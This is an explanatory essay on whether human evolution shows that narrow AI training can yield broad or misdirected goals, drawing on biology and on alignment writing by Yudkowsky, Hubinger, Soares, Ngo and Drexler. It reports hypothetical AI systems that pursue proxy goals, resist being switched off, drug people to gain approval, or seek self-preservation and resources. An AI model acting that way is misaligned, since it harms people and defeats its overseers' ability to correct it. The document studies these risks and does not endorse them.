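# Human evolution as an argument about narrow training: does a single objective produce narrow goals?

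## The argument and the terms it uses

Discussions of artificial intelligence often use human evolution as an example of a process with a single criterion that produced a creature with many aims. Natural selection sorts inherited variants only by how far they spread through later generations. It produced humans who want food, sex, safety, friends, a good reputation and music, and some who want to know how the tides work. Hardly anyone wants to spread their genes for its own sake. In his essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, describes the result as "a thousand shards of desire".

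Some writers on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, take this as a warning, because engineers also tend to train a system against a single measure. If selection for one thing gave humans many wants, they argue, then training on a narrow objective does not guarantee that a system's goals will be narrow. Others reply that the breadth of human wants came from the particular circumstances of evolution, or that evolution is a poor guide to training. In this dispute, the *outer objective* is the measure by which a selection or training process keeps some variants and discards others. A *learned goal* is what the resulting organism or AI system pursues.

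### Inclusive fitness, and what an animal wants

Suppose hares in a cold valley differ in the thickness of their coats, and their young inherit the difference. If thick-coated hares leave more surviving young, thick coats become more common with each generation without anyone choosing them, which is natural selection in its simplest form. A gene can also spread through relatives, because they are likely to carry copies of it. An animal that helps its sister raise her young therefore helps spread some of its own genes. Biologists use the term *inclusive fitness* for an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives, with the relatives' offspring weighted by relatedness.

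In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours an act of help when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *r* their relatedness (a half for full siblings, an eighth for first cousins). The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had made the same calculation when he joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins.

*Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels* (Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues, 2010) reports five adoptions among 2,230 litters in the Yukon over 19 years, all by relatives of the orphans. One adopting mother already had four young, and her relatedness to the orphan was 0.368. Adding a fifth pup lowered each of her own pups' chances of living to the next spring. Summed over the four pups, and halved because a mother shares half her genes with each, that reduction comes to about 0.070.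 The orphan's chance of survival in the enlarged litter was about 0.21, which multiplied by 0.368 gives a gain of about 0.078. The adoption therefore raised her inclusive fitness by only 0.0079, and the researchers calculated that a second orphan would have turned the gain into a loss. In two other cases, a nursing relative lived nearby but did not adopt the orphans, and the same calculation showed that adoption would have lowered her inclusive fitness. Five adoptions is a small sample, but the pattern is what Hamilton's rule predicts.

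None of this requires a squirrel to do arithmetic or care about genes. Gorrell and colleagues did not know how the mothers assessed relatedness, but guessed that they recognised the orphan's dead mother as a neighbour. Biologists distinguish between ultimate explanations of why a behaviour exists and proximate explanations of how it works, as Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) summarise in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*. For example, birds migrate because food and mating sites shift with the seasons (ultimate), but the shortening days trigger the migration (proximate), and the birds probably do not know the two are connected.

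The objective that selected for a behaviour can differ from the goal the animal acts on. Long-tailed tits whose own nests have failed often help feed another pair's chicks, and they recognise relatives by calls learned when young. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, calculated that this helping satisfies Hamilton's rule on average. Yet a substantial share of helpers feed unrelated chicks and gain no fitness from it. Inclusive fitness explains why helping spread, but the individual bird acts on something cruder.

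Scholars disagree about how literally to take these concepts. *The inclusive fitness controversy* treats it as an open question what, if anything, Hamilton's rule explains about social evolution. Some critics deny that fitness is an objective in any useful sense.

### How broad human wants are

A *motive* here is a lasting tendency to seek some kind of thing for its own sake, so wanting a bus ticket does not count. Psychologists have tried many times to list the motives that all humans share. *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs* (Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues, 2010) revised Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs using evolutionary biology and listed seven: immediate physiological needs, self-protection, affiliation, status, finding a mate, keeping a mate, and parenting. The list is a theoretical proposal based on earlier findings about humans and other animals.

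Kenrick and colleagues removed self-actualization, which Maslow had put at the top of his hierarchy and by which he meant needs such as a musician's need to make music or a researcher's need to find things out. They thought that such strivings belong, by function, to status and mating, since skilled musicians win admirers. They added that a person practising the violin need have no conscious wish for status. The number of human motives therefore depends on whether they are sorted by evolutionary function, which gives about seven, or by what people actually want, which adds music and knowledge. The second count is the one that bears on AI, because a system's own goals would guide it in a new situation.

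Other lists are longer. Aunger, Foster and Curtis (2021), in *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives*, proposed fifteen motives, including disgust, hoarding, justice, curiosity and play. They put 150 statements to 510 British adults and looked for groups of answers that rose and fell together. They report support for every motive except comfort, although the fourteen-motive model missed both thresholds they had set for a good fit. Only 14% of respondents agreed that "much of what I do is designed to improve my social position", while 72% said they loved to learn new skills. People may well underreport vanity, but the gap is what one would expect if people want to learn for its own sake, regardless of how learning affected their ancestors' social position.

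Psychologists don't agree on what the human motives are or how many there are, as Aunger and colleagues acknowledge. The exact number matters little to the argument, because all of these lists contain more than one motive and none includes "spread my genes".

### How training works

A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) uses the example of telling cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, and the network has to turn those into a single answer, 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. At first its answers are worthless. Engineers define a cost function, a number that grows as the answers get worse, and then look for parameters that make it small.

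They do this by *gradient descent*. Hanada compares it to finding the bottom of a valley in total darkness by repeatedly putting down a ball, letting it roll a little, and stopping it. Each step changes each parameter θ to θ − ε(∂*J*/∂θ), where *J* is the cost, ∂*J*/∂θ is the slope of the cost at the current value of θ, and ε is a small number that scales the step. For a toy network with one parameter and the cost (θ − 3)², the cost at θ = 0 is 9 and the slope is −6. With ε = 0.1, one step moves the parameter to 0.6 and lowers the cost to 5.76. Real training repeats such steps many times and can involve billions of parameters.

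For many tasks, such as playing a game or steering a robot, nobody can label every action as right or wrong. In *reinforcement learning*, engineers instead write a *reward function*, a rule that gives each event a score. The system acts and receives scores, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the actions that led to high scores more likely. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually go through both kinds of training. They first learn to predict the next word of a text, and later stages add rewards.

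Both methods change the parameters and stop there. The engineers never write a goal into the network. They keep whatever parameters score well, and more than one pattern may do so. If many of the dog pictures show huskies in snow, Hanada points out, a network may settle on the rule that snow means dog. And once training is over, the score has no further part in what the system does. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, stress this point: from then on the actions come from the network's internal workings alone. If those workings include a search for ways to reach some end, then that end steers the behaviour, whatever the reward function was. (They may include nothing of the kind. A bottle cap keeps water in very well and pursues no goal.)

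### The hope, and the argument against it

People have understandable reasons to hope that narrow training will be safer. A program that has only played chess has had no occasion to learn about money, passwords or people, and if it pursues only checkmate, it has no use for them. Testing it is also manageable, because every situation it can meet occurs on one board. Hubinger and colleagues say that the systems of particular concern are those whose goals extend to the real world, and a narrow objective looks like a way to avoid building one.

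Human evolution is supposed to undermine that hope. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Natural selection kept or discarded inherited variants by one measure, their effect on the spread of genes.
2. This process produced humans.
3. Humans have many motives, which concern many parts of the world, and few humans pursue the spread of their genes for its own sake.
4. So a process with one narrow outer objective can produce a creature with broad learned goals.
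5. AI training resembles natural selection in the respect that matters: it keeps what scores well and does not write the goal in directly.
6. So a narrow outer objective does not guarantee that an AI system's learned goals will be narrow.

Few people dispute steps 2 and 3. Most of the disagreement is about steps 1 and 5, and about whether step 4 omits a condition that was mainly responsible for the outcome. Hubinger and colleagues use the comparison themselves, but only as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)", and they do not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

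One possible missing condition is the breadth of the environment, which is easy to overlook because "narrow training" has more than one meaning. The objective is narrow if what is kept depends on a single number. The environment is narrow if only a small range of situations ever affects that number. The learned goal can also be narrow. In chess, the objective and the environment are both narrow. In its first stage of training, a language model has an equally simple objective, predicting the next word, but the text covers nearly everything people write about. Human ancestors also faced a single criterion, but weather, parasites, gossip and the moods of rivals could all affect how well they met it. The human case therefore shows what a narrow objective can produce in a wide environment. It doesn't show what happens when both are narrow, which is the situation that someone who trusts a chess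 program has in mind.

### Divergence and breadth

Humans' learned goals differ from the outer objective, which this report calls *divergence*. The argument depends instead on the *breadth* of those goals, meaning that there are many of them or that they concern many parts of the world.

Divergence can occur even when a system has only one goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward for reaching the door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn identical scores, so training does not favor either goal over the other. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the door, or it may competently walk past the door to a red object. In the second case, its single goal is the wrong one. Redness here is a *proxy*, something that went along with the outer objective in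 training and that the system came to pursue in its own right.

A system can have broad goals without diverging from its objective. Suppose an engineer rewards a household robot for clean floors, watered plants and a fed cat, and the robot comes to pursue exactly those ends, in the proportions the engineer chose. This is possible because the objective was itself a list. When the objective is a single thing, a system that pursues many things for their own sake must have diverged from it, but a system can diverge without pursuing many things. Human evolution produced both divergence and breadth, so an experiment in which an AI system learns the wrong goal is evidence only for divergence.

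A system's activities are also distinct from its goals. A chess program guards its king, trades pieces and fights for the centre, all to win the game. Having few goals does not always make a system safe, since a system with a single goal about the whole world could do more damage than one with a dozen goals about a chessboard.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Step 6 is the weak conclusion, that a narrow objective does not guarantee narrow goals. Some people think the human case also supports a strong conclusion, that a narrow objective *tends* to produce broad goals.

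A single counterexample can establish only the weak conclusion. Humans are a counterexample to the claim that selection on one measure always yields narrow goals. They are not yet a counterexample to the more limited claim that gradient descent in a closed environment yields narrow goals, and step 5 is needed to make them relevant to it.

The strong conclusion is a claim about how often narrow objectives produce broad goals, and a single case is almost no evidence of that. Other species give the claim little support. The same criterion that produced humans also produced plants, which, as Hubinger and colleagues note, are not trying to achieve anything. Few of the species produced by selection for the spread of genes want music and mathematics. Supporting the strong conclusion would require many separate runs of selection or training, each with a narrow objective and in environments of varying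 breadth, and a count of how often broad goals appeared.

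## The case that a narrow objective does not keep goals narrow

The argument began in biology, as a dispute over what an animal is doing when its behaviour suits its genes. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) objected that many of their colleagues treated organisms as fitness-maximisers, which assess their present circumstances and do whatever will leave the most descendants. They quote the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar, who wrote in 1988 that the social strategies within a species might all express one rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", in different surroundings. He suspected that fewer than ten traits would prove truly universal. If Dunbar was right, an animal's goal could be as narrow as the measure that shaped it, and only its methods would vary.

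Tooby and Cosmides answered that an animal gets its genes at conception, so the selection that shaped them in earlier generations could not take account of anything the animal would go on to meet. The animal inherits mechanisms that solved problems its ancestors faced repeatedly, and these still work to the extent that the present resembles the past. Some of them do seek goals, in the sense that they represent a state of the world and steer behaviour towards it. But Tooby and Cosmides wrote that it is a mistake to infer from selection's tendency to raise fitness that an animal is trying to raise its own. They blamed the mistake on a human fondness for purposes, which leads even physicists to remark that a muon "wants to decay".

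They thought emotions worked in the same way. In their view, each emotion puts the whole organism into a mode that suited a kind of situation its ancestors often faced, as fear does when a predator is near. Even conscious planning sorts new situations into old categories, so that a person "meets the present only as a version of the past". So how many motives an animal has depends on how many distinct problems its ancestors repeatedly faced, and human ancestors faced many.

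Yudkowsky brought the idea into writing about AI. In an essay on Read the Sequences, a website that collects his work, he credits Tooby and Cosmides with the maxim that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers". His example is human taste buds, which suited people who lived near starvation and ate foods such as apples and roast rabbit. People now have the same taste buds but are surrounded by cheap chocolate and advertising.

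### How one criterion left humans with many wants

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a creature that cares only about inclusive fitness and works out everything else by reasoning, a design that looks better than the human one. It gives up sweets once they begin to harm it and has no use for contraception. Yudkowsky rejects the objection that such a creature would starve without an appetite, since it would eat if it knew that starvation prevents reproduction. Nor would it need a separate desire to explore, because it would investigate aimlessly if it knew how often doing so proves useful. In principle, then, a single goal can support every useful behaviour, so the many wants of humans need a historical explanation.

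His explanation begins with how much the creature would have to know to pursue fitness deliberately. People have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries, and biologists worked out inclusive fitness only in the twentieth century. An early human who tried to maximise fitness without understanding things like costly signalling (displays that impress because they are difficult to produce) would have done it badly. Genes might in principle have supplied this knowledge, but natural selection alters existing animals, and for millions of years those animals learned from rewards and could not plan far ahead.

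An animal that finds an apple tree in autumn turns the sugar into fat, lives off the fat through winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. The young arrive far too late for the animal to learn from them that it should look for apples. Genes that made sugar taste good solved this problem by giving the animal an immediate reason to find more. Yudkowsky's general rule is that a useful reward closely follows the behaviour and, over the long run, correlates with reproduction. He lists many events that meet both conditions, including food, sex, nest-building, scaring off competitors, helping siblings, forming alliances, arguing persuasively and discovering important truths. This is how one criterion produces many wants, and formal models of intermediate wants are attempts to describe that step exactly.

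Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider an ancestor about as clever as a squirrel. To make it eat for the sake of its health, natural selection would have had to find genes for a concept of health, for knowledge of how a food's look and taste relate to its healthiness, and for using that knowledge. A liking for tasty food required a much smaller change. They call the result a "mess of motivations", in contrast to the "single, unified objective" of passing on genes.

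When human ancestors became able to reason about distant consequences, they reasoned about how to get what they already liked. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky calls this "a relatively simple hack" compared with rebuilding the whole creature around fitness. A programmer giving an animal the ability to plan would have replaced its appetites with the goal they served, but natural selection cannot rewrite a working system in one go. Yudkowsky also cites the human retina, which is built back to front, as something an engineer would have designed better.

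He concedes that a billion more years of selection on intelligent creatures might produce pure fitness-maximisers, like the aliens in Niven and Pournelle's novel *The Mote in God's Eye*. He also repeatedly contrasts natural selection with a competent programmer, so his explanation by itself suggests that people who build minds on purpose could give them a single goal. Applying it to AI requires a further premise, that engineers who train neural networks are no more able to write the goal into them than natural selection was able to write it into us.

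### How a trained network could come to have its own goal

Hubinger and colleagues defend that premise. They consider networks that search among possible actions or plans for the ones that score highest on some internal measure. They call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below", because its search runs underneath the search done by training.

The network picks the behaviour π that it expects to do best on its internal measure *M*, while training picks the parameters whose π does best on the outer objective *O*. Training therefore evaluates π but not *M*, which is why the maze with red doors could not separate an *M* based on doors from one based on red. Hubinger and colleagues add a case in which the network has evidence of what the reward depends on. A button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else can light the lamp, and the reward depends on the light.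 The delay before the reward reveals that it comes from the lamp and not from the button. But a network whose *M* measures light and a network whose *M* measures button presses will both press the button as often as they can, so training cannot tell them apart.

That leaves the question of why training would produce a searcher at all, when a set of fixed habits might do. They answer with a toy model. Suppose training can do a fixed amount of selecting, *P*, measured in bits, where each bit halves the range of candidate behaviours. Suppose the environment contains *N* kinds of situation and each needs its own behaviour. If training spends everything on ready-made responses, each situation gets *P*/*N*. Alternatively, training can spend part of its budget, *f*(*x*), on a network that does *x* bits of searching for itself whenever it meets a situation. Each situation then gets

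(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

The *x* bits contributed by the network's own search do not shrink as *N* grows, because the network searches afresh each time. As an invented example, suppose *P* is 1,000 bits and building a searcher that contributes 20 bits uses 400 of them. With two kinds of situation, ready-made responses get 500 bits per kind and the searcher gets 320. With a hundred kinds, ready-made responses get 10 bits per kind and the searcher gets 26. The two methods are equal at *N* = 20. The advantage of producing a network that can work out its own answers therefore grows as the environment becomes more varied.

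"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses evolution as its example because evolution seems to have produced organisms that pursue goals of their own. Plants run on simple responses, while animals with nervous systems can act on the situation in front of them. Humans do things with no precedent in their evolutionary history, such as building computers, and use the same abilities to decide against having children. The paper's framework replaces an older notion, "optimization daemons", which came out of discussions about humans and evolution.

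Hubinger and colleagues then argue that we should expect proxies because they save computation, which amounts to Yudkowsky's explanation in different terms. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can skip the calculation. Food, community and mates are likewise much easier to pursue directly than to derive from fitness each time. A network whose internal measure consists of good proxies saves computation in the same way and can use it to make better plans.

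A network trained in small steps is also likely to learn to pursue proxies first, because pursuing the outer objective itself requires everything that pursuing the proxies does, plus an understanding of how the proxies relate to the objective. Further training might eventually add that understanding, so Hubinger and colleagues, like Yudkowsky, accept that the network's goals could come to match the objective. They presented all of this as theory. They thought that testing it on the networks of 2019 would probably require an artificial set-up, and they admit that the toy model rests on questionable simplifications.

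### When ability outgrows the training

A gap between a system's goals and its training objective could make no difference during training and still matter a great deal later. Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour will. Ancestral apes ate because they were hungry, and they could not have eaten for the sake of their genes because they did not know genes existed. Their descendants still did not eat for that reason once they could understand how eating served their genes. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace good food with a fitness calculation.

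Soares expects this asymmetry because the world corrects bad reasoning but not goals. Many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, since accurate thinking helps with almost any aim. He compares these lessons to arithmetic, which comes out the same whatever one is counting. The system's goal is a "free parameter", and nothing comparable pulls it towards what the engineers intended. In his illustration, a fictional company trains its systems in many video games and simulated environments. The systems accept being switched off and give correct answers to moral dilemmas, and the company concludes that the problem was easy. Then one system becomes able to master fields far outside its training and starts to resist being switched off.

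He admits that he is "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it" when he claims that such a leap in ability will come. He also grants that people, unlike natural selection, can foresee the difficulty and adjust the training, which is roughly what animal breeders do, though he doubts that current proposals are enough. Steven Byrnes's later review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also presents the opposite case, that good behaviour carries over further than ability. Byrnes reconciles the two cases partly by considering how much an AI system works on its own and how much people supervise it, and he is mostly pessimistic.

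*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) illustrates this with food in its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For". Aliens who knew that human taste buds evolved to detect energy-rich food might predict that humans would love bear fat with honey and salt, but would be unlikely to predict ice cream. Sucralose is a clearer example because it tastes sweet but supplies no energy. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that selection favoured people who sought out energy-rich food by favouring those who enjoyed the taste of sugar. Once chemists could separate the taste from the energy, people sought the taste even without the energy. Similarly, an AI system could learn to make people express approval and later, with more power, find that drugging them works better.

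The peacock's tail is also among the book's examples, but it is a weaker one. A tail is part of a body, so by itself it shows only that selection for reproduction can have results that look bad for survival. It bears on goals if one counts the birds' liking for such tails, as the economist Robin Hanson does when he paraphrases the book in his Overcoming Bias post *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. Hanson takes the book's central claim to be that knowing how selection or training produced a mind reveals little about what that mind will want in other circumstances. This claim about prediction is separate from those about divergence and breadth, because a learned goal could be single, wrong and easy to predict.

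In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares argues that an observer of ancestral humans could not tell from their birth rate whether they cared about reproduction. One theory is that humans care about reproduction itself. Another is that they care about various things that happen to lead to it, and will invent birth control when they can. Both theories predict that cleverer humans will have more children in the ancestral environment, so the observer would have to look for oddities, such as people gorging on honeycomb. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's good behaviour under the conditions of its training is weak evidence about what it would do with more ability. Some people dispute the premise that humans failed to care about fitness, which Soares defends in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*.

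Soares thinks today's chatbots already show signs of "shallow, superficial drives for proxies of the training targets". When asked how to help someone who shows signs of psychosis, they say the person should get some sleep, but in long conversations some have told such people that they are the chosen one. His host, Spencer Greenberg, suggests a simpler explanation, that the chatbot is doing what it received good ratings for. Soares concedes that the line between the two explanations is blurry. He also concedes that natural selection is not gradient descent, and claims only that both climb towards higher scores by small steps. *Resources for Chapter 4* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the difference between the two processes among the chapter's topics.

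### Many goals, or only a wrong one

Suppose evolution had produced a clever creature that wanted only honey. In the wild, this craving would have kept it well fed and fertile, but once it learned to keep bees, it would have eaten itself sick and neglected its young. Every step of Soares's argument would apply just as well to this creature as to humans, and so would the lamp and sucralose examples. These arguments support the claim that goals diverge from the objective that shaped them, and they don't depend on the variety of human wants, though that variety makes them more vivid.

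In lecture notes that grew out of a university course taught between 2023 and 2025, Hanada calls humans "a famous example" of a searcher whose objective differs from the one that produced it. He observes that people act for "pleasure, love and curiosity" and use contraception. He uses the example to explain why a model might behave well only while it is in training. For that purpose, human goals need to differ from evolution's objective but don't need to be broad, so a species that cared only about honey would have worked as well.

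*Thou Art Godshatter* and its sequel about the squirrel start instead from an animal that cannot foresee distant results and a long chain of events between its behaviour and its reproduction. Yudkowsky concludes that the animal will have a separate want for many of the links in that chain. Tooby and Cosmides reach a similar conclusion from recurring problems. In both explanations, the number of wants depends on how many things in the environment there were for wants to attach to.

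Hubinger and colleagues write that the more complex the environment, the more proxies are available, and the more effort a network saves by using them. Their brief argument for breadth has a gap, since a network with a hundred proxies available might still settle on one. If their reasoning is right, it does establish that a complex environment gives proxies more of an advantage.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, come closest to applying the idea of broad goals to modern AI. Under their definition of a goal, a network may learn several goals at once, some that its makers wanted and some that they did not, "analogous to humans facing conflicts between multiple psychological drives". They do not estimate how likely this is. They also do not find it very reassuring, because a system that wanted both honesty and money might look for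 ways to make money that exploit any small flaw in its idea of honesty.

Ngo and colleagues call a goal "broadly scoped" if it applies over long periods, at large scales or in unfamiliar situations. People evolved to seek the approval of those around them, and some now seek it from millions of strangers or from future generations. That goal has become broader, even though the number of goals has not changed. Ngo and colleagues suggest that training may favour broadly scoped goals because a goal with fewer restrictions can be simpler to represent. For example, "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English". They cite InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions from training in English and then followed them in French too. This is evidence that behaviour can extend beyond the examples that engineers reward, but it is weaker evidence about narrow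 training as a whole, because the model had already learned from a great deal of text before anyone rewarded it.

Ngo and colleagues also seem to disagree with Hubinger and colleagues about the effect of varied training. They expect training on a wider range of tasks to remove many misleading correlations. A network trained on doors of every colour would not learn to favour red ones. The goals that remain would be those rewarded on almost every task, and they give acquiring resources as an example. Variety could therefore leave a network with fewer but broader proxies, or it could supply more proxies to choose from. Neither paper offers a way to tell which effect is stronger.

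Ngo and colleagues discuss only broad training at length. They assume a system that learns from a huge body of data and then from rewards on a wide range of computer tasks. Soares's fictional company also uses many games and simulations, and his argument concerns systems that have become competent far outside their training. Neither argument is much evidence about a system trained in only one closed domain.

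Hubinger and colleagues give some support to people who trust narrow training. Fixed rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training need not produce a searcher. They suggest that keeping tasks highly restricted, for instance by building many specialised services instead of one general system, might make searchers with their own goals less likely. But even a task as narrow as chess has so many positions that a network trained to play well might have to learn to search, and it would then have an internal measure that could be the wrong one.

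Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. In a test with more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. Its goal had diverged from its training objective, but it was still about something inside the game.

Yudkowsky's mechanism supports the same conclusion. In a network trained only on chess, the events that could become rewarding in their own right are those that accompany winning and come before the end of the game, such as taking a queen. Ngo and colleagues note that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, formed concepts like king safety, though having a concept of something does not make it a goal. If such things did become goals in their own right, a network could have dozens of them, all about the board.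 AI Frontiers mentions chance as a source of odd traits in animals, but chance would not obviously give the network goals beyond chess, because a network that has never had any information about money has nothing from which to form a goal about it.

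## The case that the breadth came from evolution's circumstances

A network trained only on chess has nothing from which to form a goal about money. By the same reasoning, some people think humans want many things because their ancestors lived in a varied world and underwent selection for a very long time. A system trained for a few months on one task has neither the varied environment nor the long history. They accept that a single criterion produced creatures with many motives, but attribute the range of motives more to the circumstances than to the criterion.

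In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. In their account, the two went together among our primate ancestors because clever individuals gained rank and left more young. But intelligence is an adaptation that "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". The goals came from instincts, which natural selection built into even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems never went through that selection, so Zador and LeCun conclude that these systems have no survival instinct and that their intelligence can serve any goal people set.

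Zador and LeCun support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance. This is decent evidence that a particular motive depends on circumstances, since selection applied the same measure to all these animals. It is weaker evidence about breadth, because a female elephant with no interest in rank still wants food, company and a safe calf. They also say little about how people "set" a goal. Engineers set a reward function, and the system's goal is whatever it learns in training.

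*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, describes where optimists think the comparison with evolution breaks down. They argue that humans might have reason to fear evolved minds from a distant galaxy, but not minds that humans make themselves.

### Drexler's account of what selection acts on

K. Eric Drexler (2019) develops this position in more detail in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argues that researchers often make biological assumptions about AI without noticing. They assume that an advanced system will exist continuously as an individual, learn from its own experience and pursue goals in the world. Software doesn't have to do all of this, as an organism does, because people can copy it, start it for one job and update it from outside. Drexler contrasts the measure of success for organisms, "reproductive fitness", with the measure for software, "fitness for purpose".

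Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, attributes the difference to what is selected. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, and every living thing descends from an unbroken chain of DNA copying billions of years long. An animal that died before breeding passed nothing on, so self-preservation had to come before everything else. AI developers select parameters, network designs and training procedures by how well they perform tasks, not by whether a particular system continues to exist.

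The essay's title overstates its argument. Drexler grants that AI systems can behave in goal-directed ways, and even act to preserve themselves, because they have learned such patterns from their data, but he denies that survival organises all their behaviour the way it organises an animal's. When he revised the essay in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*, he listed claims he was not making, including that AI systems cannot pursue goals ("they can and do"). He still claims that current methods do not produce basic survival drives unless something else introduces them.

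Drexler also argues that the burden of proof is unequal, because pessimists have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he has to show only that some designs do not. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks disaster is inevitable. But the weak conclusion from human evolution, that a narrow objective does not guarantee narrow goals, also requires only one example, and it is compatible with Drexler's claim.

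Drawing on Drexler, the philosopher Maarten Boudry suggests in *What Does AI Want?* that people use the word "goal" for two different things: the fixed drives that evolved creatures have in every situation, and the narrow targets of digital systems, which depend on the context. He adds that these systems want nothing "beyond what has been programmed into them". That claim is hard to reconcile with the maze with red doors, where a network could acquire a goal that nobody programmed.

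### Open environments and closed ones

An *open environment* is a setting in which an unlimited variety of situations can affect success. Droughts, bad meat and jealous neighbours all affected how many descendants a human ancestor left, so selection could favour a feeling suited to each, such as thirst, disgust or concern for one's reputation. Caring about droughts would not help a chess program win more games, so training would not favour that concern.

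Drexler's 2019 report gives a further reason to expect narrow systems in closed domains. Abilities require computing time and a larger network. If engineers penalise both, stronger training will remove whatever the task does not need. Drexler compares this to vehicles: a race car cannot carry a load of passengers, and a bus will never set a land speed record. He thinks well-optimised components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". A system is also limited by its information, since it cannot work out the contents of Wikipedia from physics alone. These are good arguments about a chess program, but they depend on a bounded task and on engineers who penalise waste, as Drexler says.

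In *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) argues that in a rich environment a designer has to let an agent make its own decisions, as the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues also suggests. A list of the right response to every situation would never end in a large world, and an agent with a short list gets stuck like a minor character in an old video game. Like Hubinger and colleagues, Page thinks that working out the effect of every action on reproduction would be too much for an animal.

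The best-known claim that a rich environment produces variety is the "reward is enough" hypothesis, which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed in 2021. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) summarises it as the view that an agent in a rich environment needs only simple rewards to develop the many abilities that make up general intelligence. The article calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and says that its supporters mostly repeat that reward is enough instead of offering specific evidence.

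Even if the hypothesis is right, it concerns abilities rather than motives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to Silver and his co-authors, quotes them as saying that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". An agent that maximises reward might learn to see, plan, remember and negotiate, all for the sake of that one reward, like Yudkowsky's imaginary creature that cares only about inclusive fitness. A rich environment therefore explains why a creature needs many skills. Explaining why it has many wants also requires a reason why it cannot pursue the single goal directly, such as the short foresight of Yudkowsky's squirrel.

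*Scalar reward is not enough* bears more directly on motives. It argues that intelligent agents need to weigh conflicting objectives and may not learn to do so if their reward is a single number, so it recommends rewards with a separate number for each objective. It also considers whether an agent given only one overall reward could develop several internal ones, which is roughly what Yudkowsky thinks happened to our ancestors. If the paper's main argument is correct, engineers who want flexible systems may deliberately give them several objectives, which would explain broad goals without any accident.

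Drexler's report describes how researchers have already borrowed one human motive. Agents struggle to learn a long sequence of actions when only the final outcome earns a reward, so researchers gave some of them an artificial "curiosity" that leads them to seek out new experiences. An animal that must eat in autumn to have young in summer faces the same difficulty, but evolution took millions of years to solve it, while a few researchers solved it for these agents. Drexler still doubts that curiosity, imagination and imitation would produce anything like a human's life goals, even in a system that applies them to an unlimited range of tasks, as long as each task is bounded.

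Drexler's view and the argument from open environments therefore differ on large language models. These models learn in a wide environment, so Drexler cannot attribute narrow goals to a narrow environment. He has to rely on the other half of his case, that nothing in training selects for survival and that the tasks have an end. Experiments that vary the environment while holding the criterion fixed could test how much the environment matters by itself.

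### Goals that are useful for almost anything

A system might try to preserve itself even if none of its ancestors ever had to survive. Drexler recalls the computer scientist Marvin Minsky pointing out, in about 1990, that a very narrow goal can lead to an enormous one. A system that wanted to play the best possible game of chess could have reason to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalised the idea as *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same few means. His list includes staying in existence, keeping its goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources.

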